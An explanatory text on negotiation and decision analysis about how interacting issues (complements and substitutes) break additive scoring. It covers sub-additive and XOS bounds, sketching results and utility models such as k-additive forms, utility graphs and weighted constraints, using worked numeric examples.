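Research on prediction seems to offer a more general defence of weighted sums. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviews studies in which simple weighted sums predicted outcomes better than experts did. In one, an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and college selectivity had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that psychology students later received from their teachers, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings. Dawes says such models work well when the variables can be scaled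 so that more of each predicts a better outcome, whatever the values of the others. The machine and training meet this condition, but the couch and chair do not.

Fischer shows that the condition is not enough. He generated 1,000 random alternatives with three, six or nine attributes, each valued between 1 and 100, and calculated how closely an additive score could approximate two kinds of utility, both of which rise with every attribute. When the utility included products of pairs of attributes, the correlation was 0.96 with three attributes and 0.99 with nine. When it included a single product of all the attributes, the correlation was 0.68 with six and 0.48 with nine. This is an extreme case, because a product of nine numbers as large as 100 can be far larger than the other terms. Still, the results suggest that a weighted sum is much more accurate when there are many modest links between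 pairs than when a package is worth little unless every part is present.

A high correlation is weak evidence that a score will lead to a good choice. The best additive score for the machine and training has a correlation of 0.92 with the true values, yet a negotiator who followed it would sell one item at a loss. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, constructed 24 ratings from two cues that combine only by multiplication, and a weighted sum of the cues had a correlation of 0.93 with the ratings. In the same data, raising the second cue from its lowest to its highest level adds 10 points to the rating when the first cue is at its lowest and subtracts 4 when the first cue is at its highest. Correlation measures accuracy across all the cases, but a negotiator signs only one deal. With complements, the best deal is often the complete package, where an additive score can have its largest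 error.

Stewart (1996) simulated people choosing among alternatives with the help of additive scores. The scores identified their preferences well despite missing criteria, overlapping criteria and inconsistent answers, as long as these faults were moderate and the analyst took enough care over how value changed within each criterion. But the simulated people had additive preferences over an ideal set of criteria, so the result provides little evidence about how well additive scores handle strong complements.

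### How the fault shows during talks

The clearest sign is that a negotiator keeps disagreeing with the score about packages. The company's negotiator refuses to take both backups at a price of 10, although the score shows a gain of 2. The factory's negotiator presses for the machine and training at 8, although their separate values add up to only 4. Both negotiators are valuing the packages correctly, but an analyst may blame the disagreement on stubbornness or poor arithmetic.

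Another sign of complementarity is a weight that changes between interviews. Before the talks, the buyer says training is worth 2. Once the draft contract includes the machine, the buyer says 8. An analyst who treats the difference as noise and averages the answers gets 5, which is wrong in both situations. Recording the draft deal next to each answer would have shown that the value of training depends on the machine.

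Data from real users of negotiation software show similar disagreements. *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* cites Vetschera's analysis of thousands of negotiations on Inspire, an online system that uses additive scoring. In about 25% of them, the negotiators' behaviour did not fit the utilities they had stated beforehand. The paper also reports that only 20.8% of negotiators were willing to accept changes to a settled deal that, according to their stated utilities, would have improved it for at least one side without making it worse for the other. It suggests that people's preferences changed during the talks. The same pattern could arise if the scoring left out interactions between issues, and these figures don't show which explanation is right.

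A negotiator may also reject a highly rated package because they overlooked part of it. Fischer notes that people judging whole alternatives tend to consider only a few attributes and make random errors, which grow with the number of attributes. Stewart found that additive scoring was potentially very sensitive to shifts in the reference point from which people judge gains and losses, and that the way an analyst asks the questions can cause such shifts.

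The analyst can tell these causes apart by repeating both questions about training, once with the machine in the deal and once without it, and stating each time what else the deal contains. If the buyer again answers 2 and 8, the issues interact. If the answer to the same question has moved from 2 to 5, the buyer has learned something, changed preferences or started judging from a different reference point. Answers that scatter in both directions suggest random error.

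A surprising preference for a mixture doesn't always mean that the issues interact. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, by Bouyssou and Pirlot, describes someone who would rather have three pairs of pants than three jackets, but would rather have three of each than six pairs of pants. No fixed value per garment fits these preferences, but a weighted sum does if scores within an issue can rise unevenly. If the first three pairs of pants are worth 5, the next three add 1 and three jackets are worth 4, the person prefers pants to jackets by 5 to 4 and the mixture to six pairs of pants by 9 to 6.

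The errors can show which issues are linked. The analyst asks the negotiator to price a dozen varied packages, subtracts the score from each price and sorts the differences by pairs of issues. The machine and the training are complements if the differences are positive for packages with both or neither and negative for packages with only one. The opposite pattern indicates substitutes.

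## What sub-additive bounds tell you about a package

The values of individual items can sometimes limit what a package of interdependent items is worth, though they cannot give its exact worth. If each of two backup services is worth 6 alone, and neither makes the other more useful, both together are worth between 6 and 12. For the machine and the training, the individual values set no upper limit.

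### Definitions

Let v(S) be what a package S is worth to a party, with v = 0 for the reference deal, and let A ∪ B be the package that contains everything in A and everything in B. The party's utility is

- sub-additive if v(A ∪ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B) for all packages A and B
- super-additive if v(A ∪ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all packages A and B with no item in common
- submodular if v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {x}) − v(T) whenever T contains all of S and x is not in T

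A utility is monotone if more is never worse, so that v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever T contains all of S. Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption if the party can throw away what it does not want.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) gives an example of each kind of dependence. A diner offers $40 for a steak dish with a fine wine but only $10 for either alone. A shopper offers $10 for a blue shirt or a red one, but only $10 for both.

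With two items, sub-additive and submodular both mean that the interaction is not positive. The two conditions are no longer equivalent when there are three or more items.

### Issues with more than two options

These definitions apply to items that a deal either includes or leaves out. In *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012) extend them to a buyer who takes part in several auctions at once, each with many possible outcomes. They give each auction an empty outcome and set the buyer's value to zero when every auction's outcome is empty. They take a complete outcome and compare the deals that keep some parts of it and leave the rest empty. The buyer's utility is sub-additive in their sense if the inequality holds for every complete outcome.

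In a negotiation, each issue's empty outcome is its value in the reference deal. Suppose the employee in Wachowicz's example starts from 3,000 PLN, 20 days of holiday and no paid insurance. An offer of 5,000 PLN, 25 days and paid insurance is a package of three changes, worth 40, 10 and 20 points separately. Six offers change all three issues, and the inequality must hold for the parts of each offer.

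Whether a utility is sub-additive can depend on the reference deal, just as the sign of the interaction between the couch and chair depended on the order of the options. If the furniture buyer already has a mismatched pair, replacing either piece gains 8 but replacing both gains nothing, so the utility is sub-additive, though not monotone. If the buyer starts with a matched pair, replacing one piece loses 8 and replacing both loses nothing, so the same preferences are super-additive.

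### The range for a package

If a utility is sub-additive and monotone, then for every package

highest single value ≤ value of the package ≤ sum of the single values

The lower bound holds because the package contains its best item and more is never worse. For the upper bound, split off one item at a time:

v({a, b, c}) ≤ v({a}) + v({b, c}) ≤ v({a}) + v({b}) + v({c})

The backups have a range of 6 to 12 and a true value of 7. The two shirts have a range of $10 to $20 and a true value of $10, the bottom of the range. Independent items are always worth the top of their range. Since both ends can occur, the items' single values alone can't give a narrower range.

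If n items are each worth the same amount separately, the top of the range is n times the bottom. Twenty items worth 1 each could be worth anything from 1 to 20 together. The range is much narrower, relative to the total, when one item is worth far more than the rest. Items worth 50, 2 and 1 separately are worth between 50 and 53 as a package, which may be precise enough to sign a deal.

Knowing the value of a group of items narrows the range further. Three items worth 4 each are worth between 4 and 12 together. If the party also knows that two of them are worth 5 together, the range for all three is 5 to 9.

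Sub-additivity also limits what an item can add to a draft deal, because v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S) cannot exceed v({x}). So if the seller's costs are additive, adding an item that costs more than it is worth alone cannot raise the joint value of any package.

When costs are not additive, they need their own range. Suppose each backup costs the seller 3 alone, but the two could share some equipment. If costs are sub-additive and monotone, the two backups together cost between 3 and 6. Their joint value is then at least 6 − 6 = 0 and at most 12 − 3 = 9.

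### Complements have a floor but no ceiling

For a super-additive utility, the same splitting argument gives a lower bound: a package is worth at least the sum of its single values. The machine and the training must be worth at least 2 + 2 = 4 together. They are worth 10, but the same single values would also allow a package worth 1,000. The machine, training and power line are worth 9 only as a complete set, so their single values are zero and the lower bound is zero too.

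The main asymmetry between substitutes and complements is that a party that adds up single-item values can overestimate a package of n substitutes by a factor of at most n, but can underestimate a package of complements by any factor. With complements, it also cannot safely discard items that cost more than they are worth alone, because that would rule out both the machine and the training.

If a deal contains both kinds of dependence, the sum of the single values is neither a floor nor a ceiling for the package's value. For the buyer who wants the machine, the training and both backups, the single values add up to 16 and the package is worth 17. Without the training, they add up to 14 and the package is worth only 2 + 7 = 9. The highest single value, 6, is still a floor in both cases, because adding an item never lowers a package's value.

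Grouping complementary issues can restore the upper bound. Syrgkanis and Tardos rule out complements between auctions but allow any kind of dependence within one. The buyer can likewise treat the machine and training as one issue with four options, and the backups as another. The groups are worth 10 and 7, so the bounds on the whole package are 10 and 17, and its true value is 17.

### From additive to sub-additive

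Sub-additive utilities vary widely in how well they behave. Lehmann and colleagues put the main classes in order, from the narrowest to the broadest, and each class below includes all the earlier ones:

- **Additive:** a package is worth the sum of its single values.
- **Gross substitutes:** if the prices of some items rise, the party still wants the items it had chosen whose prices have not changed.
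- **Submodular:** an item never adds more to a larger package than to a smaller one inside it.
- **XOS:** the party has several lists of item values, and a package is worth its highest total on any one list.
- **Sub-additive:** a package is never worth more than the sum of its parts.

With two items and a monotone utility, the last four classes are identical. Lehmann and colleagues use three-item examples to separate them. The first example is submodular but not gross substitutes. Its items are worth 2, 2 and 4, and any package of two or more is worth 4. A company might face this choice if it needs four units of storage and can buy from two small suppliers or one large one. At prices of 0, 1 and 2, it buys from both small suppliers. If the first small supplier raises its price from 0 to 2, the company switches to the large supplier and drops the second small one, even though the second one's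 price has not changed.

The name XOS comes from a notation for bids in auctions. In *Learning Valuation Functions*, Balcan, Constantin and colleagues (2011) explain XOS with a traveller choosing a destination. Each destination has its own list of values for activities such as dining and skiing, and the traveller goes to the one where the chosen activities have the highest total. An XOS utility need not be submodular. For example, with three items, any one or two could be worth 2 and all three worth 3. This utility is XOS because it can be built from four lists, one giving every item a value of 1 and the others each giving a different item a value of 2 and the rest 0. It is not submodular because the third item adds 1 after the second adds nothing.

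*Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations* (2026) describes a valuation as XOS if every package has supporting prices. These are item prices that add up to the package's value, but never to more than the value of a smaller package inside it. Prices of 3.5 for each backup meet both conditions, since they add up to the pair's value of 7 and neither exceeds 6, the value of one backup alone. The machine and training have no such prices, because any two prices that add up to 10 include one of at least 5, and each item is worth only 2 alone.

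Some sub-additive utilities have no supporting prices either. In another example from Lehmann and colleagues, any one item is worth 2, any two are worth 3, and all three are worth 5. If three prices add up to 5, the two highest add up to at least 3⅓, which is more than any pair is worth. *A Unifying Hierarchy of Valuations with Complements and Substitutes* (2014) gives an equivalent definition of XOS, which implies that three items can be worth at most half the total of their three pair values. That limit is 4.5 here, but the three items are worth 5, so the utility is not XOS.

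*q-Partitioning Valuations* (Bangachev and Weinberg, 2023) interprets the difference as a cost-sharing problem. Suppose a service costs 2 for one town, 3 for two and 5 for three. No matter how the three towns divide the 5, some pair pays more than the 3 it would pay on its own, and so has a reason to leave. If two of the towns act as a bloc, the bloc can pay 3 and the remaining town 2, and neither gains by leaving. Stable shares exist for every division into two blocs if the costs are sub-additive, but for every number of blocs only if the costs are XOS.

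A set of weighted sums can still approximate a sub-additive utility fairly closely. Syrgkanis and Tardos prove that if the utility is also monotone, the highest of several weighted sums can come within a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m of it, where m is the number of issues. For 20 issues, that factor is about 3.6. But this may require a very large number of sums. The standard way to write a submodular utility in this form, called XOS, uses one sum for every order in which the party could add the issues to the package, and 20 issues have more than two quintillion orders.

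### How well a short summary can do

Twenty yes-or-no items form over a million packages, so researchers have asked how accurately a much shorter description can estimate a package's value. They call the description an α-sketch if, for every package, the estimate is no higher than the true value and the true value is at most α times the estimate. Its length may grow no faster than a fixed power of n, the number of items.

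The values of single items already give an n-sketch if you estimate a package's value as that of its best item. *Are Gross Substitutes a Substitute for Submodular Valuations?* (Dobzinski, Feige and colleagues, 2021) points out that adding the single values and dividing by n gives the same guarantee. *Sketching Valuation Functions* (Badanidiyuru, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) proves that every monotone sub-additive utility has a sketch with a factor of roughly √n. For 100 items, that suggests a factor of 10 instead of 100, but this leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

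Cohavi and Dobzinski (2018), in *Faster and Simpler Sketches of Valuation Functions*, give a simpler proof. Its main idea is easiest to see for an XOS utility in which every list values every item at 0 or 1. Consider the packages worth some amount k:

1. If k is at most √n, the sketch only needs to record which items are worth 1 alone. An estimate of 1 for any package that contains such an item is within a factor of √n.
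2. If k is larger, the sketch stores groups of k/2 items that are worth k/2 each. The groups do not overlap, and it keeps adding them until no more can be found. At most 2√n of them fit among n items.
3. Any package worth k contains k items that one list values at 1 each. At least half of these must be in the stored groups, since otherwise the remaining items would form another group.
4. One group therefore shares at least k/(4√n) items with the package. The size of the largest overlap is a safe estimate of the package's value, within a factor of 4√n.

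The sketch does this for every k and uses the highest estimate.

Building a sketch requires asking the party questions. In a value query, the party says what a package is worth. In a demand query, the party sees a price for every item and says which package it would buy. For submodular utilities, Cohavi and Dobzinski need about n^1.5 value queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For sub-additive utilities, the number of value and demand queries they need is proportional to n. But a demand query can be very hard to answer, because the party has to find its best package among all possible packages.

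Value queries alone are much weaker for sub-additive utilities. Badanidiyuru and colleagues show that no deterministic method using a manageable number of value queries can do much better than the factor of n that single values provide. In their proof, one large package is worth far less than others of its size, and a method that asks about packages one by one can easily miss it.

Some limits also hold no matter what kind of question you ask. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that short sketches cannot approximate all XOS utilities, and therefore all sub-additive ones, within a factor much better than √n. Even for gross substitutes, *Submodular Functions* (2010) rules out a general factor better than about the cube root of n.

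Balcan and colleagues show that the sketch can be simple for any XOS utility: a party gives each item some points, adds them up and takes the square root, and the result is within a factor proportional to √n of the true value. With 24.5 points for each backup, this gives 4.9 for one and 7 for both, compared with true values of 6 and 7. They also study learning from examples, where the estimate has to be good only for most packages of the kind already seen. A factor of roughly √n is then possible for sub-additive utilities even if the learner sees only whether the party accepts or refuses a quoted price, which is often all a negotiator sees.

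Utilities with more structure allow better summaries. Badanidiyuru and colleagues show that a short sketch can be as accurate as desired when licences cover overlapping regions and a package is worth the population it reaches. *Sketching Stochastic Valuation Functions*, by Vojnović and Wang, describes sketches that are accurate to within a constant factor for some packages whose items have uncertain values, such as a team that performs as well as its best member.

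These results describe what happens as the number of items grows, and they can be of little use for 20 items. Cohavi and Dobzinski's general guarantee multiplies √n by at least 128, so it is looser than the range you get from the values of single items. For 20 overlapping licences and an error of 10%, Badanidiyuru and colleagues' proof requires 1.08 million sample points, slightly more than the number of packages.

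### Sub-additive does not mean easy

A logistics firm can rent up to three depots. One customer needs one depot, another needs two, and each contract is worth 1. With one or two depots the firm can serve only one customer, and with three it can serve both. Each depot costs its owner 0.4.

| Depots | Worth to firm | Cost to owner | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
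| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The firm's utility is sub-additive because, however you split the three depots into two groups, each group is worth 1 alone. But parties who add one depot at a time will stop at the first, because a second lowers the joint value from 0.6 to 0.2. They never discover that three would raise it to 0.8.

Lehmann and colleagues call this a hidden complementarity. Once the firm has one depot, each of the other two adds nothing alone, but together they add 1. Their interaction is then 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so they are complements. A utility is submodular exactly when no two items are complements, whatever the party already has.

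Adding items one at a time can miss the best package even when the utility is submodular. Suppose the small storage suppliers cost 1 each and the large one costs 2.5. The large supplier gives the highest joint value of any single supplier, 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so it is added first. Adding a small supplier to it then only increases the cost, but the two small suppliers together would give 4 − 2 = 2.

Suppose a search always adds the item with the largest net gain and stops when no item's net gain is positive. Dobzinski and colleagues state that this search finds the best package at every set of item prices if and only if the utility is gross substitutes. Lehmann and colleagues show that, with three or more items, gross substitutes requires certain differences in value to be exactly equal, so a small change in one value can break the condition. Interactions make search difficult in other ways too,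 but the depot example shows that this search can fail even when no package is worth more than the sum of its parts.

### Accept, reject or investigate

A party can use the bounds to screen a package before valuing it as a whole. The table assumes that adding to a package never lowers its value. "Accept" means the package at that price is better than no deal, though a smaller package might be better still.

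| Dependence between the items | Accept if the price is below | Reject if the price is above |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-additive | the highest single value | the sum of the single values |
| Super-additive | the sum of the single values | no limit from single values |
| Both kinds, or unknown | the highest single value | no limit from single values |

The company should accept both backups at a price of 5 and refuse them at 13. At 10, it could gain up to 2 or lose up to 4, so it needs to know what the two are worth together. They are worth 7, so it should refuse. The factory can accept the machine and training at 3 based on their separate values alone. At 8, it can't decide from those values and needs to value the package as a whole.

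It is usually best to start by asking what the whole package is worth, because the answer replaces the entire range. If the package is too large to value directly, the party can value groups of items that are used together and apply the bounds to those groups. It should then compare the package with smaller ones. The company would gain 1 from buying both backups for 6, but 3 from buying only one for 3.

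The most dangerous mistake is to reject a package because its price exceeds the sum of its parts' separate values when some of those parts are complements. Lehmann and colleagues think that assuming no complements is often justified, but admit that it is unclear how far the assumption holds in practice. Checking pairs cannot establish that complements are absent, since the machine, training and power line pass every pair check that starts with nothing bought. Before rejecting a package, the party should ask whether any group of items works only as a complete set, and price each such group as a single item.

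## Choosing a model that records the dependence

A negotiator who finds that issues interact needs a utility model that can represent the interactions. Such models differ in which preferences they can express, how many numbers they need, and what questions a person has to answer to supply those numbers.

### The full table

The simplest model is a list of what every deal is worth. It can express any preference, including the one for the couch and the chair, and it is usually the best choice for three or four yes-or-no issues, which allow only 8 or 16 deals. Each additional issue doubles the length of the list, so 20 issues need 1,048,576 entries. A list also makes poor use of answers, because learning the value of one deal doesn't help you predict the value of another.

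### Multiplicative and multilinear utility

Keeney and Raiffa's formula for two issues extends to any number, as long as mutual utility independence holds for every group of issues. According to Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, the utility is then either a sum of single-issue functions or a product of them plus a constant. Their example is a person for whom being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. If H and W are 1 for yes and 0 for no, the utility is

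(1 + 2H)·(1 + W) − 1

The machine and training also fit this pattern, as ⅔·[(1 + 3M)·(1 + 3T) − 1]. With 20 yes-or-no issues, the multiplicative form needs 21 numbers, one factor for each issue and one constant in front. The buyer can supply them by pricing each item alone and then one package.

The form needs few numbers because it makes a strong assumption. The interaction between any two items, starting from no purchase, must equal the product of their single values divided by the constant in front. The machine and training fit a constant of ⅔, since 2 × 2 / ⅔ = 6, but the backups need −7.2, since 6 × 6 / −7.2 = −5. The formula has only one constant, so a buyer who wants all four items cannot use it. It also cannot represent the machine, training and power line, which are worth 9 as a set and nothing separately, because items with single values of zero would never interact.

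The multilinear form needs a weaker condition, that preferences between gambles on each single issue do not depend on the other issues. It has a separate constant for every combination of issues, so it can mix complements and substitutes. But the number of constants can double with each new issue, and for yes-or-no issues the form needs as many numbers as the full table. It saves work when there are few issues with many options. For example, three issues with ten options each form 1,000 deals, but a multilinear utility needs only 32 numbers: eight intermediate points on each issue's curve, and the values of the eight deals that give each issue its best or worst option.

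The conditions behind both forms fail for the couch and chair, because the buyer's preference between the couches reverses when the chair changes.

### Adding terms for pairs and larger groups

A k-additive utility keeps the single-item values and adds a correction for each group of up to k items that interact. The first two examples need k = 2:

- machine and training: 2M + 2T + 6MT
- two backups: 6A + 6B − 5AB

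Each letter is 1 if the deal includes the item and 0 if not, so the last term counts only when the deal includes both. The same kind of formula works for the couch and chair. If x is 1 for a modern couch and y is 1 for a modern chair, the value is 10 − 8x − 8y + 16xy.

The analyst calculates the terms from the smallest packages upwards. The term for each group is the value of that package minus the terms for all the smaller groups inside it. For example, the logistics firm's depots are worth 1 alone, 1 in pairs and 2 as a set of three. Each pair gets 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the set of three gets 2 − 3 + 3 = 2. The pair terms are negative because any two depots are substitutes, and the positive term for the set of three is the hidden complementarity.

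If the reference deal is worth zero, a 2-additive utility over 20 yes-or-no issues needs 20 + 190 = 210 numbers, and a 3-additive one needs 210 + 1,140 = 1,350. With four options per issue, the 2-additive utility needs 60 + 1,710 = 1,770.

The k-additive form is sometimes longer than a table of packages and their values. In *Multiagent Resource Allocation in k-additive Domains*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues give the example of a party that values any single item at 1 and every other package at 0. With 20 items, a table that leaves out worthless packages needs 20 entries. The k-additive form needs 1,048,575 numbers, one for every non-empty package, because each larger package needs its own number to correct the sum of the numbers for the smaller packages inside it.

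Chevaleyre and colleagues expect small values of k to be enough in many applications, because dropping the terms for the largest groups will often give a good approximation. They argue that the larger a package is, the harder it is to estimate what the whole adds beyond its parts, and the less likely it is to add much. This is an argument from plausibility, and it fails for complete sets such as the machine, training and power line, whose whole value is in a single term, 9MTP.

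If the analyst drops a term, they should adjust the remaining numbers to compensate. The best 2-additive approximation to 9MTP misvalues every deal by 1.125, while deleting the term without adjusting the rest misvalues the complete package by 9.

### Overlapping groups and utility graphs

Most of the 190 possible pairs in a 20-issue negotiation probably don't interact. Fishburn's model from 1967, now usually called generalized additive independence, takes advantage of this by adding up one function for each group of related issues. The groups can overlap. If training and a maintenance plan both depend on the machine but not on each other, the utility is

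u(machine, training, maintenance) = f(machine, training) + g(machine, maintenance)

A generalized additive independence model is correct exactly when the party is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to every combination of options within each group of issues. The party's ranking of options on one issue can change depending on what is agreed on the others. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) points out that the additive and multiplicative models both require that ranking to stay constant.

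A utility graph shows the structure as a drawing, with a point for each issue and a link between issues that interact. In the four-item example from Robu and Klein, the buyer's utility is

7x₁ + 5x₂ − 5x₁x₂ + 4x₂x₃ + 4x₂x₄

The graph has a negative link between items 1 and 2, and positive links from item 2 to items 3 and 4. It uses five numbers instead of separate values for the 15 non-empty packages. Items 1 and 3 have no link, but whether the buyer should take one can still depend on the other, because both affect whether item 2 is worth having. Once the parties settle item 2, the other three become independent, which makes it possible to split a large graph and search the parts separately.

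Bacchus and Grove prove that every utility has a graph of this kind that shows exactly which sets of issues become additively independent once the parties fix the issues that separate them in the graph. The utility is then a sum of functions, one for each maximal set of issues that are all linked to one another. When three issues form a triangle, the graph doesn't show whether they interact in separate pairs or all three together. Robu and Klein avoid this ambiguity by using hypergraphs, in which a single link can join three or more issues.

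### Asking about one group at a time

The value of a group has no meaning by itself if the group shares an issue with another. Suppose the maintenance plan is worth 1 alone and adds 4 to a deal that includes the machine. The machine's own value of 2 can go into either function:

| | Machine and training | Machine and maintenance | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's value in the first function | 10 | 4 | 14 |
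| Machine's value in the second function | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Each deal has the same total in both versions, so a buyer asked only how much the machine-and-training group contributes has no single right answer.

Fishburn's solution is to choose a default option for every issue and ask about packages in which everything outside the group is at its default. With no purchase as the default, the value of all three items is

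value(machine, training) + value(machine, maintenance) − value(machine) = 10 + 6 − 2 = 14

The subtraction removes the machine's value, which both packages include.

In a large negotiation, even these questions can be tiring if each one describes a complete deal. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, prove that a question about one group needs to mention only the issues in that group and any others that appear with them in another group. For example, the person might compare one combination with a gamble between the best and worst combinations in the group, while those other issues stay at their defaults. The analyst then needs at most two questions about complete deals per group to put all the groups on a common scale.

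Braziunas and Boutilier tested the method on a car-rental problem with 26 issues and about 62 billion possible configurations. The model had 13 groups of up to five issues and 378 numbers. A program asked simulated customers yes-or-no questions, each about one group, always choosing the question with the largest expected improvement in the final choice. Fifty questions chosen this way cut the loss from choosing the wrong car by at least half, while 100 random questions cut it by at most 20%. So a person doesn't have to supply every number before the model becomes useful. But the simulated customers never gave inconsistent answers, and the program already knew the groups and their common scale.

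### Learning the graph from other buyers

A seller often cannot question the buyer. *Modeling Complex Multi-Issue Negotiations Using Utility Graphs* (Robu, Somefun and La Poutré, 2005) describes a seller that learns from the buyer's counter-offers. The seller starts with a graph of every link that might exist between issues, drawn by experts or taken from past deals. After each counter-offer, it finds the groups of linked issues where the buyer asked for something different from the last proposal. In each of these groups, it raises its estimate of what the requested combination is worth to the buyer and lowers its estimates for the other combinations.

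In simulated negotiations over 50 items, this produced packages with about 97% of the highest possible joint value, even when interactions were strong. The seller's task was easier because its initial estimates were correct on average and its graph contained every true link.

Robu and La Poutré (2006), in *Retrieving the Structure of Utility Graphs Used in Multi-Item Negotiation*, remove the need for an expert to draw the graph. They borrow a method from online shops that recommend products on the basis of other customers' purchases. It works in four steps:

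1. The seller collects one record from each past negotiation, showing which items the buyer asked for or bought.
2. For every pair of items, it calculates the correlation between buying one and buying the other.
3. It treats the highest positive correlations as likely complements and the lowest negative ones as likely substitutes.
4. It keeps enough of these links to balance the expected loss from missing true links against the loss from including false ones.

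If p and q are the shares of buyers who took each item, and r is the share who took both, the correlation is

(r − p·q) / √(p·(1 − p)·q·(1 − q))

Suppose that 40% of past buyers took the machine, 40% took training and 30% took both. If the choices were unrelated, only 16% would have taken both. The correlation is (0.30 − 0.16)/0.24 ≈ 0.58, so the seller adds a positive link between the two.

The method can find links that aren't there. If item 1 complements item 2, and item 2 is a substitute for item 3, buyers will rarely take items 1 and 3 together, even though they don't interact directly. A shared cause can also produce a false link. For example, high salaries and long holidays could appear linked because senior employees tend to get both. Each link therefore has to be confirmed by the buyer's own choices.

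Robu and La Poutré simulated buyers negotiating over 50 items with 75 links, 50 positive and 25 negative. They found that 1,000 past negotiations were enough to recover the links fairly accurately. When they tested how errors in the graph affected later negotiations, the seller could miss no more than about 15% of the true links and still reach 90% of the highest joint value. A graph with three times too many links reduced joint value by only about 4%. The seller can correct a false link during the talks by moving its value towards zero, but it cannot learn the value of a link that is missing from the graph. A seller who is unsure about a link should therefore include it. These results depend on buyers having similar patterns of dependence, and real customers may be less alike than the simulated ones.

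### Weighted constraints

The models so far describe interactions between items, but some preferences are easier to describe as conditions, such as "a small order is useful if it arrives early". A weighted constraint expresses such a condition by giving a value to a region of the deal space. A deal's total value is the sum of the values of the regions it falls in. *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents* (Ito, Hattori and Klein, 2007) builds a bidding protocol for software agents around utilities of this kind. Its example is engineers designing a car, who cannot simply add the value of a carburettor to the value of an engine.

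Suppose a factory is negotiating the size of an order, from 1 to 10 tonnes, and the delivery week, from 1 to 10. It has three constraints:

- A small order of 1 to 4 tonnes in weeks 1 to 4 would fill a gap in its stock, which is worth 6.
- A large order of 7 to 10 tonnes in weeks 7 to 10 would supply a new production line, which is worth 8.
- Any delivery in weeks 3 to 8 would arrive while the unloading crew is available, which is worth 3.

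Adding up the regions gives the value of every deal:

| | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Weeks 5–6 | Weeks 7–8 | Weeks 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 tonnes | 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5–6 tonnes | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7–10 tonnes | 0 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 8 |

There are two peaks, worth 9 and 11, because the two most valuable regions do not overlap, while the third region raises part of each. If the parties start at the lower peak and change the order by one tonne or one week at a time, they must pass through deals worth 3 or less to reach the higher one. A weighted sum cannot reproduce this pattern, for the same reason it failed for the couch and chair. It would give the two peaks the same total as the two deals that swap their delivery weeks, but those totals are 20 and 6.

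Describing three regions, each with one value and two limits per issue, takes at most 15 numbers, compared with 100 deals in the full table. A k-additive utility over yes-or-no items is a special case in which each term corresponds to a group of items, and its region contains every deal that includes the whole group. For the backups, the region for each one is worth 6, and the region where both are present is worth −5.

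The main practical advantage is that people can state such conditions in their own words. The main weakness is that the score changes abruptly at the edge of a region. Moving a large delivery from week 8 to week 9 lowers the factory's score by 3, while moving it from week 7 to week 8 doesn't change it. If the crew's availability declines gradually, the factory needs several smaller regions to represent it. The factory also has to remember every condition that matters, because a deal in a forgotten region looks worthless.

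### Which model to use

| Model | Numbers for 20 yes-or-no issues | What the person has to value | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1,048,576 | Every deal | Too long to fill in |
| Multiplicative | 21 | Each item alone and one package | Cannot mix complements and substitutes |
| Multilinear | Up to 1,048,576 | Combinations of best and worst options | Too many constants |
| 2-additive | 210 | Single items and pairs | Misses sets of three or more |
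| 3-additive | 1,350 | Single items, pairs and threes | Small errors in answers build up |
| Utility graph with 20 links | 40 | Single items and linked pairs | Misses links left out of the graph |
| Weighted constraints | One value and a set of limits per region | Conditions that matter | Sharp edges and forgotten regions |

With up to four or five yes-or-no issues, a party should fill in the full table. With more issues and only one or two links per issue, a utility graph is the best default. If three or four items work only as a set, the party can fill in a small table for that group and leave the rest of the graph as it is. Weighted constraints suit dates, quantities and other issues with thresholds. The multiplicative form is worth trying when nearly all the issues interact in the same direction, but the party should check it against the price of at least one large package.

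The density of the links matters as well as the number of issues. Robu and Klein think density is probably more important for finding efficient deals, and their main tests use about as many links as issues. If a negotiation has 20 issues and 100 links, a complete model is unlikely to be worth the effort. It is more practical to evaluate the few packages that the parties are seriously considering.

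Finally, the choice depends on how many questions the person is willing to answer. Naming a price for a package is harder than choosing between two packages, but it gives more information. When Robu and Klein simulated a mediator searching for efficient deals, the mediator needed about 4 to 5.5 times as many questions when it asked for comparisons as when it asked for values. Naming prices is therefore the better option for someone who can do it with reasonable confidence.

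### When there are only a few answers

A model overfits when it has so many free numbers that it reproduces the person's answers, mistakes included, but predicts other deals badly. The 3-additive utility is most at risk, followed by the 2-additive one. With 210 free numbers and only 40 answers, many versions of a model fit the answers perfectly but predict different values for other deals. Weighted constraints can also overfit if the analyst draws a small region around each package the person rated.

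Even a full set of answers can give inaccurate interactions, because the model calculates them by subtracting prices, and the errors in those prices can add up. If every price may be wrong by 1, the interaction of a pair may be wrong by 3 and that of a group of three by 7. The errors grow further when the model predicts the value of large packages. With 20 items, a 2-additive model values the complete package at the sum of all 190 pair values minus 18 times the sum of the single values. If the buyer overstates the value of one item alone by 0.5 and prices the other items and every pair correctly, the model undervalues the complete package by 9.

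The multiplicative form has few numbers to fit, but its predictions depend heavily on the assumption that one constant governs every interaction. Suppose three items are worth 2 each and every pair is worth 10. A multiplicative utility values all three together at 42, and a 2-additive one values them at 24. Both models fit the values of the single items and pairs exactly, so the party's own value for all three is needed to tell which model is closer.

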